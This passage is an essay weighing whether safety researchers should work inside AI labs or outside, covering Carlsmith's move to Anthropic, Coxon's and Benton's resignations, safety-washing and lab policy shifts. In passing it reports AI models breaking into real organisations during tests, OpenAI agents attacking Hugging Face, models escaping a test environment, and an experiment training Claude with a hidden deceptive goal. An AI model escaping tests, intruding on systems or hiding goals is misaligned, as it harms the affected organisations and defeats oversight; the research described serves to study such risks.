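Safety staff seem scarce across the industry. In *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, Olson (March 2026) estimated that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight. That suggests a few hundred people, in an industry where Anthropic alone employs thousands. Olson called the estimate rough, and any count depends heavily on which jobs qualify as safety work.

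### How much the ten would really get

Readers of *Ten people on the inside* argued about the 3% figure. One commenter, who had persuaded Shlegeris to raise it, reasoned that if the company has around 1,000 researchers, ten of them make up 1% and might expect 1% of the computing power. The commenter thought they could get more because many of their requests would be obviously reasonable and useful to the company in other ways.

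Another commenter, whom others called Rohin, started from the same 1% but lowered his guess to 0.3%. He reasoned that safety staff would not need much computing power and that the company would presumably find their work less useful than its other researchers' work. At a company with 100,000 chips (an invented number), Shlegeris's ten people would have 3,000 and Rohin's would have 300. OpenAI had promised its Superalignment team a fifth of the computing power it then had, spread over four years, and reportedly did not deliver it. A third participant thought even that promise had probably amounted to less than 3%.

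Rohin did not think the budget settled much, because people can do useful safety work with 0.3%. His main objection was that "approximately zero useful things" can be done without making someone else's work harder, because production systems are complicated and even asking a busy colleague for information is a burden. A defender of the essay answered that he was generalising too much from Google, whose systems are more complicated than most. Rohin said he might be, but he would bet that more Anthropic and OpenAI employees would agree with him than disagree. He conceded one exception, a kind of after-the-fact checking of how the company uses its own AI, which would inconvenience people only slightly.

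The sceptics also thought that a well-chosen ten might do something, but that ten AI safety researchers picked at random probably would not. The defender agreed that some of the ten would need hustle and political skill that are unusual among safety researchers. Other commenters pointed out that the company could stop teams from sharing information, or decide that worried people cause trouble and stop hiring them. It might also refuse to let the ten publish their evidence of danger.

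Shlegeris's claim still holds after these objections, but in a narrower form. The argument over computing power weakens it little, because even the critic with the lowest estimate thought that amount was enough. The objection about other people's work is more serious, since it leaves the ten with few things they can do. The essay therefore gives a good reason to stay to an engineer who is tactful, stubborn and able to put up with an unpleasant workplace, but a much weaker one to a researcher whose talent is for theory.

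### Carlsmith goes to Anthropic

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had worked at Open Philanthropy since 2019, took a job at Anthropic, the company where Shlegeris thought extra people mattered least. He explained why on 3 November 2025 in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (Carlsmith, 2025). He said he would help write the document that sets out how Anthropic's Claude models should think and behave. He thought this was an unprecedented technical and philosophical problem and that his background suited him to it. He had been writing about AI development from a distance for years and wanted to see how his ideas held up in practice. He was not sure he was right to go, but he thought it was plausible enough to try.

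Carlsmith began with an objection to the job itself, to which he gave some weight. Most of the danger from AI with harmful aims may come from systems that disobey their instructions, and better instructions would not fix that. Writing down that an AI must not take over the world is much easier than building one that complies. But he thought an obedient system could also be dangerous, in the way that King Midas got exactly what he asked for. He also expected the wording of the instructions to affect how well a system follows them, and to matter for other risks, such as powerful people misusing AI.

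He then addressed the charge that Anthropic does more harm than good. He first answered that it probably does more good, because he feels worse when he imagines the AI industry without it. He admitted two weaknesses in that test: Anthropic's staff would be doing something else if the company did not exist, and some of them might do more good if spread across other organisations. He was less sure of the company's value than he wanted to be.

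His second answer was that a person can do good even inside an organisation that does harm, although he accepted that an employee should normally expect to strengthen whatever the organisation is already doing. He named Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez as people whose safety work at Anthropic seemed right to him.

Others think the most important task is to restrain the labs, and that this is easier from outside. Carlsmith agreed that restraint is extremely important but wanted safety research to continue as well, since a pause is mostly useful for the research people do during it. He also argued that a lab can help with restraint by sharing evidence of danger and supporting regulation. But in a footnote he was wary of any story in which Anthropic does such things at a crippling cost to its business, which is a large qualification because a real halt would cost the company a great deal.

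He had little defence against the complaint that Anthropic already employs too much of the field's talent, and said he was "mostly just biting the bullet".

The post is unusually harsh about his new employer's business. Carlsmith put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits, and thought Anthropic itself might play an important part. He did not believe any company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and wrote that in a wiser and better coordinated world, nobody would let any of them try. He thought the only viable justification for trying was that somebody else would do it anyway, so his position depends heavily on the premise that Karnofsky defends.

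He set himself several conditions. Anthropic would approve what he wrote about his work there, but he could publish freely on everything else as long as he made clear that he spoke only for himself. If he could no longer do roughly the public writing he wanted to, he would treat that as a strong reason to leave. He would arrange his finances so that he would be comfortable if he resigned or if Anthropic's shares lost their value. He would stay in touch with people who disagreed with the company and not feel obliged to defend it. If he came to think the move was a mistake, he hoped to say so and leave.

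The condition about writing is the easiest for an outsider to check. By the end of January 2026, Carlsmith's forum profile listed a talk and a long essay published since he started the job. Both were about the character of AI systems, so they are weak evidence of how free he would feel to criticize Anthropic. His other conditions are vaguer. He wrote that Anthropic might one day have to drop out of the race on its own, and that he wished he were more confident it would. He did not say what should trigger this, and a reader asked him about it.

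Another reader found it incredible that anyone could write what "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic" and then work there. This critic accused Carlsmith of using convoluted reasoning to excuse a decision he knew was wrong, and thought he should be lobbying for an international treaty instead. Somebody replied that Carlsmith might just weigh the objections differently. That reply is fair, since listing the arguments against a choice doesn't make the choice wrong. But the critic was right that Carlsmith said very little about what else he might have done.

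### Salary, loyalty and judgement

The case for working inside depends on employees continuing to see the risks clearly. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* predicts that they will not, and tells recruits in a heading to expect assimilation. To steer a lab, a person has to gain influence in an organisation committed to speed without losing their own views, then push against the company's financial interests and survive the backlash. The essay cites the safety staff who left OpenAI as a sign that people have already tried this and failed.

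Pay is the more obvious pressure, and 80,000 Hours reports that some employees stay longer than they think they should because of it. Colleagues' views may matter just as much. Most people at a lab believe in what it is doing, because those who don't tend not to apply. A newcomer who hears the same view from every friend and colleague may gradually adopt it without ever hearing a good argument for it.

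The guide's remedies are to keep friends outside the company, stay ready to quit, and keep asking whether quitting has become harder. These are sensible, but they rely on the person whose judgement may be slipping to notice it. But someone who treats every change of mind as corruption also cannot learn from the job. Carlsmith refused to promise that his views would never move closer to his colleagues', because his colleagues might turn out to be right. Writing down a condition for quitting in advance and giving it to a friend outside the company would help with both problems, as long as the friend can check whether it has been met.

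In later discussion of the post, he said that he would accept Anthropic shares for now, partly for what he could give away and partly for his own security, and might give them up later. Karnofsky has a larger interest. He is married to Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, so he would have a stake in the company wherever he worked. 80,000 Hours also has a link to disclose, since its largest funder is the organisation that Karnofsky co-founded and Carlsmith worked for. The best-known defenders of inside work are therefore more closely connected than their separate bylines suggest, which is a reason to check their premises carefully but not to assume they are false.

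### Safety work that helps the product

Good safety research can also speed up AI development. People pay for systems that do what they are told. Training on human feedback helped sell chatbots, and critics expect other safety research to do the same. *Several promising software engineers have asked me* argues that researchers can use tests for dangerous abilities as targets to improve on, and that a better understanding of how models work could help engineers make them more efficient. It says most safety work at the labs "enables or excuses continued scaling". A main part of the case for working outside is the charge of safety-washing, which is that such work also makes a company look better than it is.

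80,000 Hours accepts that safety research can speed up the whole field but guesses that a lot of it still reduces risk overall. It says that training ever larger models probably does most to bring dangerous AI closer, while adapting a finished model does less. It suggests avoiding any job whose main effect is to speed up progress, and acknowledges that people disagree strongly about which safety research has helped.

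It adds that slower progress now is not always safer. If researchers hold back while the world's supply of chips keeps growing, a later project could use all those chips at once and advance very quickly, leaving less time to study systems that are nearly dangerous. A cautious company that moves fast might also keep reckless ones out of the lead. Both points depend on facts that nobody has established, and the second also assumes that the company is in fact cautious.

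The ten employees Shlegeris describes in *Ten people on the inside* can introduce only what their colleagues will tolerate. One reader suggested that they look for precautions that improve the product, which managers would gladly adopt. This is a problem for the inside argument, because those precautions would also increase sales and give the company more money for its next model. But an employee who avoids all such work may find that the company adopts nothing they propose.

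Jacob Coxon took a position between these two when he resigned from Anthropic. According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he called the labs' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but did not call it fake. Someone who stays at a lab could agree with him and conclude that the work needs more people.

### Who would take the job instead

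Lab employees make two arguments about the person who would likely replace them. The first is that they aren't to blame if the work is harmful, because that person would have done the same harm. The second is that they deserve credit, because that person would have been less careful.

80,000 Hours considers it a weak defence to say that someone else would do the job anyway. A company usually offers a job to the candidate it expects to do it best, so the runner-up would probably have done the harmful work a little worse. High salaries and rapid hiring also suggest that the labs are short of skilled people, in which case a new recruit adds to the total work rather than just displacing someone. And by ordinary moral standards, people should not do harm themselves, even if someone else would otherwise do it.

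Some people reply that one person's effect on progress is tiny. An anonymous adviser quoted by 80,000 Hours noted that about 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, in 2021, so one more researcher adds one part in 6,000. The adviser thought a well-placed person was likely to benefit safety by much more. But this comparison treats all researchers alike, and someone training the largest models at a leading lab probably speeds up progress far more than the average conference author. 80,000 Hours is wary of the reasoning because people can use it to excuse almost anything.

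*Several promising software engineers have asked me* points out that the claim to credit requires a person to be no better than their replacement at making AI powerful but noticeably better at making it safe. This is possible on a product team, where an engineer who cares about safety may well be more careful than the next engineer in line. It is much less likely on a safety team, because nearly everyone who applies to one cares about safety. The runner-up for a job on Anthropic's alignment team might be just as worried and careful, and almost as good at the work.

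The defenders' best answer is that safety jobs need rare skills, so whoever was hired instead might share the worry but do much worse work. Carlsmith relied on a similar argument when he wrote that he was especially well placed to help with Claude's instructions. Such a claim is hard for outsiders to test and for the person making it to judge fairly.

### An example with invented numbers

Suppose a lab offers an engineer a safety job. Let one point stand for a one-in-a-million cut in the chance of an AI catastrophe. All the numbers here are invented, and nobody knows how to measure the real ones.

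If she takes the job, her safety work is worth 10 points. The runner-up's would have been worth 4. The company prefers her because she is the faster engineer, so she also speeds up the development of dangerous AI by more than the runner-up would have, and that extra speed costs 3 points. The difference she makes is her safety contribution, minus the replacement's, minus the extra speed-up:

10 − 4 − 3 = +3

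On these figures, she should take the job rather than leave it to the runner-up. The table shows how easily different guesses would reverse that answer.

| Case | Her safety work | Runner-up's safety work | Her extra speed-up | Difference she makes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First guess | 10 | 4 | 3 | +3 |
| Her safety work is weaker than she hoped | 8 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| She speeds the company up more | 10 | 4 | 5 | +1 |
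| The runner-up is nearly as good at safety | 10 | 9 | 3 | −2 |
| The company would leave the job empty | 10 | 0 | 5 | +5 |

Whether the engineer does good or harm by taking the job depends on the runner-up's safety work. If that work is worth more than 7 points, she does harm, even though her own safety work is excellent and worth more than three times the harm from the extra speed. In the last row there is no runner-up, so all of her speed-up counts against her. She still does the most good there, because without her nobody would do the safety work. The last row describes Shlegeris's careless company, while a lab with many strong safety applicants is more like the row above it.

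People with different beliefs could get different results from the same calculation. Someone who thinks safety work mostly serves the product would put the extra speed-up above 6 points, which would make the first guess negative even if the company had good intentions. Someone who thinks a cautious company should stay in the lead might count its extra speed as a benefit.

The sum also leaves out what the engineer would do if she turned the job down. If she could add 5 points at an independent evaluator that would otherwise leave the position empty, the lab is the worse choice, even though she would do some good at the lab. Carlsmith wrote that much of his uncertainty was about whether he could do more valuable work elsewhere, and that he would not explain his thinking.

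## The case for working outside

An engineer can use the replacement calculation to estimate how much difference one person makes at a lab. Many people who work outside the labs have objections that the calculation leaves out. Some think nobody should take part in a project this dangerous, however small their effect on it. Others think the public cannot restrain companies whose work it cannot see, or that working at a lab gradually distorts a person's judgement of the lab. Critics also accuse safety staff of safety-washing.

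Both sides often conflate these four arguments. Each needs a separate answer, because a reply that works against one may be irrelevant to another.

| Reply | Complicity | Visibility | Distorted judgement | Safety-washing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outsiders lack access to models and information | No | Partly | Partly, since outsiders judge with fewer facts | Yes, where research needs inside access |
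| Resignations remove the careful people | No | No | Yes, for the company's judgement | Partly |
| A rival fills the gap | Only if results decide what is wrong | No | No, since this is the belief in question | Partly |
| Independent bodies depend on the labs' cooperation | No | Yes | No | No |

### Complicity

Most people accept that it is wrong to expose strangers to a serious risk of death without their agreement. According to the complicity argument, building superintelligence exposes everyone to such a risk, hardly anyone has agreed to it, and a researcher who helps to build superintelligence shares the responsibility.

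Coxon's resignation thread is the best-known statement of this view. *A Blunt Warning from an AI Researcher Who Just Quit Anthropic* (Revkin, 2026) reprinted it in full. Coxon wrote that no other human activity is as dangerous, and called entering the final stage of the race a "hubristic gamble that should not be launched from a private company's Slack". Slack is an office messaging program, and his point was that a few companies' employees were deciding something that affects everybody. He also wrote that trying to solve alignment at speed should require "extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available".

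In the thread, Coxon accused both of his former employers of acting irresponsibly. *Anthropic Researcher Quits* (Gonzales, 2026) reports that he told WIRED the same week that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" compared with OpenAI, and that he did not believe it was cutting corners on safety. These statements are consistent if he objects to the race itself, since a company can be the most careful participant and still be wrong to take part. Better testing at Anthropic would not answer that objection, because the company would still be racing.

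The usual reply is that a rival would fill the gap. Samuel Marks, who leads an Anthropic team that works on overseeing AI systems, said in a personal capacity that companies keep building partly because they fear "less responsible" competitors (reported by Nolan). Anthropic made the same case in a June 2026 post about AI that improves itself, saying that slowing down would be good but that letting the least cautious developers catch up "could leave everyone less safe" (quoted by Olson in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why race ahead?*).

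Whether this is an answer depends on what makes participation wrong. Suppose the chance of extinction is 10% whether Anthropic races or drops out, because another company would take its place. Quitting would then save nobody, so a person who judges actions by their results has no reason to quit. But someone who thinks it wrong to help impose the risk still has the same reason as before.

Coxon's position falls somewhere between the two. His standard of proof would permit racing if there were no better way, so his dispute with Anthropic is largely about whether the labs can coordinate. He thought the attack on Hugging Face had made agreements between American labs more likely. According to Gonzales, Coxon suggested that Anthropic and OpenAI begin with limits on AI that improves itself, and that international agreements could follow. He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, and wrote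 that this might take something as costly as a temporary ban on making models more capable. Anthropic has also argued for legally enforceable ways for competitors to coordinate. Coxon and Anthropic therefore want similar rules but disagree about what a researcher should do until those rules exist.

The rival argument also assumes that a careful company could control what it builds. Olson asks why an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems, would make anyone safer just because it began at Anthropic. After Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. If nobody can control a superintelligence, it hardly matters who builds it first. Defenders can answer that a careful company is more likely to notice the danger and stop, but the company would then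 have to accept losing its lead.

Olson's article also includes a sceptic, Amjad Masad, the head of the software company Replit. He expects bottlenecks that will take years to clear and doubts that any explosion will be as dramatic as Anthropic thinks. If he is right, researchers at the labs are taking part in something much less deadly, and they have much less reason to hurry because being first would matter less.

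One critic in the effective altruism movement compared building AI to research on dangerous viruses. People in that movement who worry about pandemics do not usually found companies that engineer viruses to contain them better than competitors would. The comparison is imperfect, because the virus engineers would be starting a race, while the AI labs are already in one. But anyone who accepts the comparison has to explain why a race makes it acceptable to do work they would otherwise refuse.

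The charge of complicity applies more naturally to people who make models more powerful than to safety staff. Coxon had worked on pretraining, and a former colleague told the Hindustan Times that he was "building the brain". A safety researcher can reply that she is reducing a risk others create, much as a doctor might at an unsafe mine. Coxon's late move to safety research did not lift his "feeling of impending doom", according to The Free Press Journal. That explains why he left, but it doesn't give other people a reason to think safety research is wrong.

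He also asked less of his colleagues than of himself. He urged lab researchers to consider whether to put their heads down because "it's happening anyway", or to "take this moment to call for different conditions", which an employee can do without resigning.

### Visibility

Joe Benton published his reasons three days after Coxon's thread. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026), he shared Coxon's fear and described the same moral trap. Many of his friends in the labs felt that if they stopped, less conscientious people would replace them, and that if they carried on, they might take part in enormous harm. But he explained his move to METR mainly by what outsiders can see. His reasoning has four steps:

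1. Society should consider managing how fast AI improves. Even holding progress at its current pace, instead of the much faster pace the companies want, could be a win.
2. Engineers can probably build the technical means to do this. The missing parts are political will and legal cover, since companies that agreed to hold back together could break the antitrust laws against collusion.
3. Political will is unlikely while the most advanced work is invisible to everyone outside the companies.
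4. Independent assessors can show that outside checks are possible, which would change the companies' incentives.

The case for his choice of job also depends on him adding more to those checks than he would to a lab's safety team, which he did not try to prove. The question of who would otherwise have done the job applies to METR too, since it might have hired somebody almost as good.

Anthropic's security incidents support his third step. In July 2026 the company disclosed that its models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during tests that staff had mistakenly connected to the internet. In August it found a fourth case, from January, while assembling transcripts to share with METR, according to Gonzales. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and reported no other cases that were as serious. The public therefore did not know about the fourth break-in for more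 than seven months, and the company apparently found it only because it was preparing for an outside review.

Anthropic also had to correct its explanation. It first said the models seemed to believe the systems were part of the exercise. In September it said this had been too strong, and that the models had discounted signs that they were on the real internet and carried on recklessly. A company can get such a judgement wrong without hiding anything, and people with no stake in the answer are more likely to question it.

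Outside checks that rely on published material are much weaker, because an outsider who works only from documents can judge a company's promises but doesn't learn about its accidents until the company announces them. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, grades companies on their policies, governance and disclosures. In the summer of 2026 it gave Anthropic a C+ overall and OpenAI a C, with a D+ for each on existential safety. It used evidence available by 3 June, so the grades don't reflect the attack on Hugging Face in July or Anthropic's fourth incident.

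The strongest reply to Benton is that outsiders who need a company's permission to see anything important may see only what it is comfortable showing. Computertrends' *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI* relays a Financial Times report that Anthropic refused to let Britain's AI Security Institute test its Claude Mythos 5.1 model before release. The newspaper said the American government might have pressed companies not to give foreign state bodies access, but this had not been confirmed. If the government did, an evaluator could lose access even when the company wanted to cooperate.

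An evaluator that depends on access also has a reason to soften its criticism, because a harsh report might mean it isn't invited back. But a soft report would reassure the public without good grounds. This arrangement is fragile even if METR has never held back for this reason. Benton thought that no single organisation could do the job. Besides incident reports and independent assessments, he wanted companies to disclose how fast capabilities were growing and how close they were to AI that improves itself. Legal duties of this kind would largely remove this dependence on access, but outsiders first have to persuade governments to impose them.

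There is also some doubt about what outsiders should measure. OpenAI recently published perplexity figures for its models, which show how well they predict text, with lower numbers meaning better prediction. A model that always gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of eight. Zarkesh called these figures some of the most closely guarded facts at any lab and thought publishing them was an act of good faith, since OpenAI had no assurance that competitors would do the same. Regulators could use them to see how quickly models are improving. But as he pointed out, prediction is only a rough guide to the harm a model can cause, because later training and safety filters also affect what it does. Shared tests of dangerous behaviour would be more informative, but they may be too hard to run, and they are getting harder as models fail in less obvious ways.

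Even good information might not persuade politicians to act. In the week after Coxon's warning, President Trump said that a "strong and smart" president was the only guardrail the country needed, and China dismissed the fears as "fearmongering", as the Hindustan Times reported. Benton could answer that politicians find it easier to dismiss one man's testimony than measurements from an independent body. That is plausible, but it can't be tested until an independent body produces alarming measurements.

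A safety researcher who leaves a lab for an evaluator does not slow the lab's model-building. The lab keeps its lead, so the objection that a rival will take its place does not apply here. The evaluator can also examine the rival, if the rival allows it.

### Distorted judgement

Zarkesh makes the fullest version of this argument in a letter to his former colleagues. Their trust in their company made it easier to excuse compromises that kept it ahead. He was gradually disturbed by how much it seemed to take for the company to make any decision that risked its falling behind.

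He thought the company's strategy had drifted as a result. Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It then aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually came to think it desirable to push towards AI that improves itself. He also noted that it had removed a commitment to pause on its own under certain conditions. Another example was zero data retention, under which the company does not store a customer's conversations. Anthropic decided to end it and then reversed the decision, which he blamed on competition.

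Some early investors came away from conversations with the company's leaders believing that it had promised not to push the frontier, while some employees later said this had been a general aim and never a commitment. Both recollections suggest that the company once meant to hold back more than it later did.

Zarkesh attributed the drift to Anthropic's incentive to keep thinking badly of OpenAI. The company justifies its speed largely by its distrust of everyone else who might lead, so a more charitable view of OpenAI would make its own acceleration harder to defend. He believed that individuals face the same pressure, because people who think of themselves as altruists find it extremely uncomfortable to consider that their work may be harmful. He did not recognise how much this had distorted his own reasoning until he left.

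Coxon noticed something similar after much less time at the company. He told Axios that there sometimes seemed to be "excessive paranoia of OpenAI, excessive paranoia of China", which could help justify pushing ahead. Sharma had admitted to a similar struggle in his farewell letter, although he did not connect it with rivals. All three had left by the time they said so. Colleagues who looked at the same evidence and concluded that the company was right would mostly have stayed, and would have had little reason to write publicly about it.

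Anthropic's distrust of OpenAI may be well founded even if it is convenient. Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI and stopped trusting its leaders before they had a company of their own to justify. According to IT之家, Zarkesh accepted that the distrust had historical reasons. He also recognised that OpenAI might favour limits based on perplexity because they would suit its competitive position. An Anthropic negotiator who suspected this would not be deluded.

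The things Anthropic gives up are better evidence about the company than its staff's beliefs. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* describes an exchange in which Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic's policy work, asked what Anthropic even was. Calvin listed the company's recent conduct, including computing deals worth $500 billion, the abandoned commitment to slow down alone, and a letter to Congress about the hacking incidents that the company later walked back. He also cited its remark that "you can't do safety from second place", which is almost exactly the belief Zarkesh describes.

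Amodei answered with his own list, which included the company's support for California's SB 53, aggressive filtering of biological information, a delay to its Mythos model, a clash with the American defence department and a refusal to sell to companies based in China. Mowshowitz agreed that these were substantial sacrifices, though he thought that other considerations had left the company little choice in several cases. Zarkesh himself praised recent sacrifices, such as delaying the next large training run and moving many capabilities researchers to safety work. These actions show that the company does not mistake every acceleration for altruism. Zarkesh's narrower claim, that Anthropic rarely takes decisions that might lose it the lead, is harder to test because outsiders cannot see the options it considered and rejected.

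He worried most about the consequences for negotiations between the labs. Any method of pacing AI development will favour somebody, and every proposal will have reasonable objections. Even with outside evaluators, some cases will be ambiguous, and each lab will have to trust that the others mean to keep the agreement. People who already distrust the other side can always find a respectable reason to refuse, and may not know whether it is their real reason. IT之家 reports that he also thought it hard to lead by example after alienating the people one hopes to influence.

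People who leave a lab can still be prone to motivated reasoning. Zarkesh's views shifted during his conversations with people outside Anthropic. Distance may have helped him see more clearly, or he may have adopted the opinions of new colleagues. A campaigner who has spent years calling the labs reckless would also find it uncomfortable to discover that one of them was not. Outsiders may judge more freely, but they have less information.

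The other difficulty is that the company loses its doubters. Mint's *Anthropic, OpenAI employees raise AI safety concerns* relays a November 2026 Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, about researchers at the leading companies who want to pause training more powerful models and are in conflict with managers who want to keep up in the race. Several employees doubted how seriously management took safety. If these people resigned, their own judgement might improve, but the company's would probably get worse, because those left to argue with the managers would be more comfortable with the pace.

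Zarkesh told his former colleagues to talk to people elsewhere, but he did not tell them to resign. He thought Anthropic was in "an extraordinary position" to influence AI for the better if it questioned some of its beliefs. His argument therefore supports spending serious time outside a lab's social circle. That could mean leaving for good, taking a few months away, or keeping in regular contact with people who do not depend on the company for their living.

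### Safety-washing

The charge of safety-washing is that safety work at a lab does harm by making the company look careful. Worried engineers are more willing to join a company that looks careful, and lawmakers may be more willing to trust it. If this speeds up dangerous AI or weakens regulation, it could add more risk than the safety staff's research removes. The staff would then do harm on balance, even if everyone involved were sincere.

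*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns* (Albergotti, 2025) quotes a 2025 debate in which Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, accepted that Anthropic's employees are genuinely worried. But he argued that if people this worried are building AI, "that makes it okay for anybody to build AI". He also called the company arguably the worst offender at "tractability washing", which means making an unsolved problem look solvable. His opponent, the video-maker Rob Miles, thought Anthropic was well placed to work on safety, but agreed that it would be better if nobody were moving towards superintelligence.

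In AI Now Institute's *AI company Anthropic amends core safety principle amid growing competition in sector*, Heidy Khlaaf, the research group's chief AI scientist, says that Anthropic's policies have always focused on possible future catastrophes at the expense of harm from current chatbots. Criminals have used Claude in fraud schemes and in attempts to write malware. She also thinks the company marketed itself with a "veneer of safety". Khlaaf thinks Anthropic gives too much attention to the risk of extinction, whereas Shapira thinks it makes that risk look too manageable, so evidence for one charge will often not support the other.

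A lab's reputation for safety can help it recruit people who make its models more powerful, as happened with Coxon. According to The Free Press Journal, he moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because Anthropic was known for taking safety more seriously, and he then continued doing pretraining research. One case does not show how common this is, and OpenAI lost the same skills. But Anthropic's safety staff had helped to build the reputation that attracted him.

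Careers advice can have the same effect. Soon after ChatGPT's release, a critic complained to 80,000 Hours that its job board listed posts at OpenAI and Anthropic as AI safety work. Some were in IT support, product management or general software engineering. 80,000 Hours described the jobs on its board as "handpicked" to help with the world's most pressing problems and did not warn applicants about the companies' part in the race. The critic feared that idealistic engineers would apply without knowing the history. 80,000 Hours removed one of the listings.

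The political effect is harder to trace. A draft federal bill by Anthropic leaked in late 2026. Mowshowitz thought it was stronger than the FRONTIER Act in some ways and weaker in others, and that it would have overridden so much state law that it was not clearly better than passing nothing. Because Anthropic has a reputation for caution, people may read such a draft more favorably than they would the same text from another company. But Anthropic also supported SB 53, so it has not used its standing only to resist regulation.

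One reader raised the obvious objection to the charge, asking the critic of the job board whether it would be better if nobody at these companies worked on safety, or if less worried people did the work. The critic replied that real safety work would mean narrowing what the systems are for, as engineers do with other machines, and that the companies' leaders would never agree to it. The critic saw anything less as close to a ceremonial role, and preferred that the companies drop the role and openly admit they were scaling recklessly.

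The reader did not think safety research at large companies was obviously ceremonial, and thought even a ceremonial job could be useful. Someone in that job could learn what was going on and leave a written record of internal warnings. Capabilities researchers might also take the danger more seriously if they ate lunch every day with someone who was frightened of it. The critic accepted only that these employees might become whistleblowers, and asked when they would resist if they were not already doing so.

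Some of the labs' safety research is clearly substantive. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn't destroy humanity* described a 2023 project in which Hubinger's team set out to train a version of Claude to deceive its users. The model would have a public goal, such as answering helpfully, and a secret one, to say "paperclip" as often as possible. The team wanted to see whether the training companies normally use to improve a model's behaviour would remove the deception. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, warned Hubinger not to assume that the training would fail. The result is useful whoever gets the credit, because it helps show whether a standard safety method works. Outsiders can run similar experiments on models that companies release for download, but not on a lab's newest unreleased system.

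Safety staff can also limit how much credibility they lend a lab by saying openly that the problem is unsolved, as Hubinger did when he announced that Anthropic had no plan for aligning superintelligence. Shapira could reply that the company still benefits from employing people honest enough to say so, but then it is hard to think of anything a safety researcher could do at a lab that Shapira would not count as safetywashing.

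Other critics direct the charge at Anthropic's governance. By 2023 the founders were handing control of the board to a group of outside experts with a limited financial interest in the company's success, which helped set it apart from its rivals. Critics later complained that outsiders could not tell whether the directors chosen by this group could dismiss the chief executive, because the agreement with investors was private. They argued that staff should treat Anthropic as an ordinary frontier lab until it had stronger rules. They also pointed out that the company needs its employees' trust to keep them, so employees can ask for something in return. They wanted staff to ask Amodei and the board, among other things, what evidence would lead the company to call for a halt.

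## Whether leaving or staying has changed what the labs do

A resignation or an internal protest has influenced a lab if the lab would otherwise have made a different decision. Few claims of influence pass this test. A company that announces a new policy days after a well-known employee leaves may be reacting to the departure or to another event, or it may be carrying out an earlier plan. OpenAI's quick reversal on its exit contracts in 2024 comes close, though it concerned how the company treats staff and not how it builds AI.

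Nobody can know how 2026 would have gone without Jacob Coxon, but outsiders can check whether a decision was already under way, what reasons the decision-makers gave, and whether the company then did what it had announced.

| Act | What followed | Rival explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Sharma and Hitzig resign, 9–11 February 2026 | Anthropic drops its pledge to pause, 24 February | Anthropic had loosened the same policy before |
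| Lab employees sign *Pacing the Frontier*, July | OpenAI and Anthropic pause some training and testing | Both companies' models had broken into real organisations |
| METR and a colleague investigate the Hugging Face attack, August | Amodei gives the attack as a reason to slow down | The attack was already public |
| Coxon posts his thread, 8 September | Amodei calls for a slowdown and Altman matches one commitment, 12 September | Both companies were already discussing it |
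| OpenAI tests GPT-6.1 Astra internally, by September | OpenAI shelves the October release | Scrutiny of OpenAI after the attack |
| Amodei and Altman promise to admit evaluators, 12 September | METR starts at Anthropic in October, and OpenAI names four groups in November | Both companies signed a White House accord in between |

### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

Anthropic's biggest policy change of early 2026 went against what most people who resign over safety want. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on 24 February, about two weeks after Mrinank Sharma's last day. The company had pledged to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Semafor reported that under the new version it would pause only if it also had a significant lead over its competitors.

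Sharma's resignation is very unlikely to have caused this change, since a company would hardly rewrite its main safety policy in two weeks. The coming change may instead have contributed to his resignation. His complaint about pressure to set values aside may have been partly about it, but he never said so. If anyone at Anthropic argued for keeping the pledge, they did not succeed, and his departure did not bring it back.

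Anthropic had been loosening the policy for some time. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* describes an earlier case. In the original policy of September 2023, Anthropic sorted models into safety levels and promised to define each level before its models reached the one below. In May 2025, it released Claude Opus 4 with level 3 protections because its evaluators thought the model might help novices make biological weapons. It had not yet published everything it had promised about level 4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 text was outdated and that its current policy did define the capabilities that would trigger level 4. But that policy lacked the detailed warning tests promised in 2023.

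The history of the policy also offers some support for working inside. After Anthropic published the first one, other leading AI companies wrote similar policies. Holden Karnofsky argues that a careful company can develop safety measures for its rivals to copy, and this is at least one example. However, the policy was voluntary, and Anthropic later weakened it.

### A letter, an attack and a resignation

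Before Coxon resigned, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face in July and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models soon afterwards. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, the employee letter *Pacing the Frontier* came after reports that two OpenAI models had escaped a test environment. Some of the labs' leaders signed the letter, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, so it is hard to treat it as a case of staff changing their leaders' minds.

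Both companies paused some work that summer. Nolan wrote that they had taken steps to pause training partly in response to such concerns, while they investigated what their models had done. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* attributes OpenAI's pause to the Hugging Face attack alone. OpenAI's agents had broken into another firm, which was reason enough to stop and investigate, whatever its employees had signed. The pause was also short. On 28 August OpenAI began training a model that it described as significantly more powerful than GPT-6 Astra, its most capable released model.

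Senior people were openly discussing the pace of development before Coxon posted his thread on Tuesday 8 September. On Sunday 6 September Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that no lab had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He favoured both voluntary slowdowns and binding rules. On Saturday 12 September Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He proposed that every frontier lab admit independent evaluators, that companies in democracies agree on common limits, and that governments then seek a wider agreement that includes authoritarian states. Anthropic would do the first of these unilaterally.

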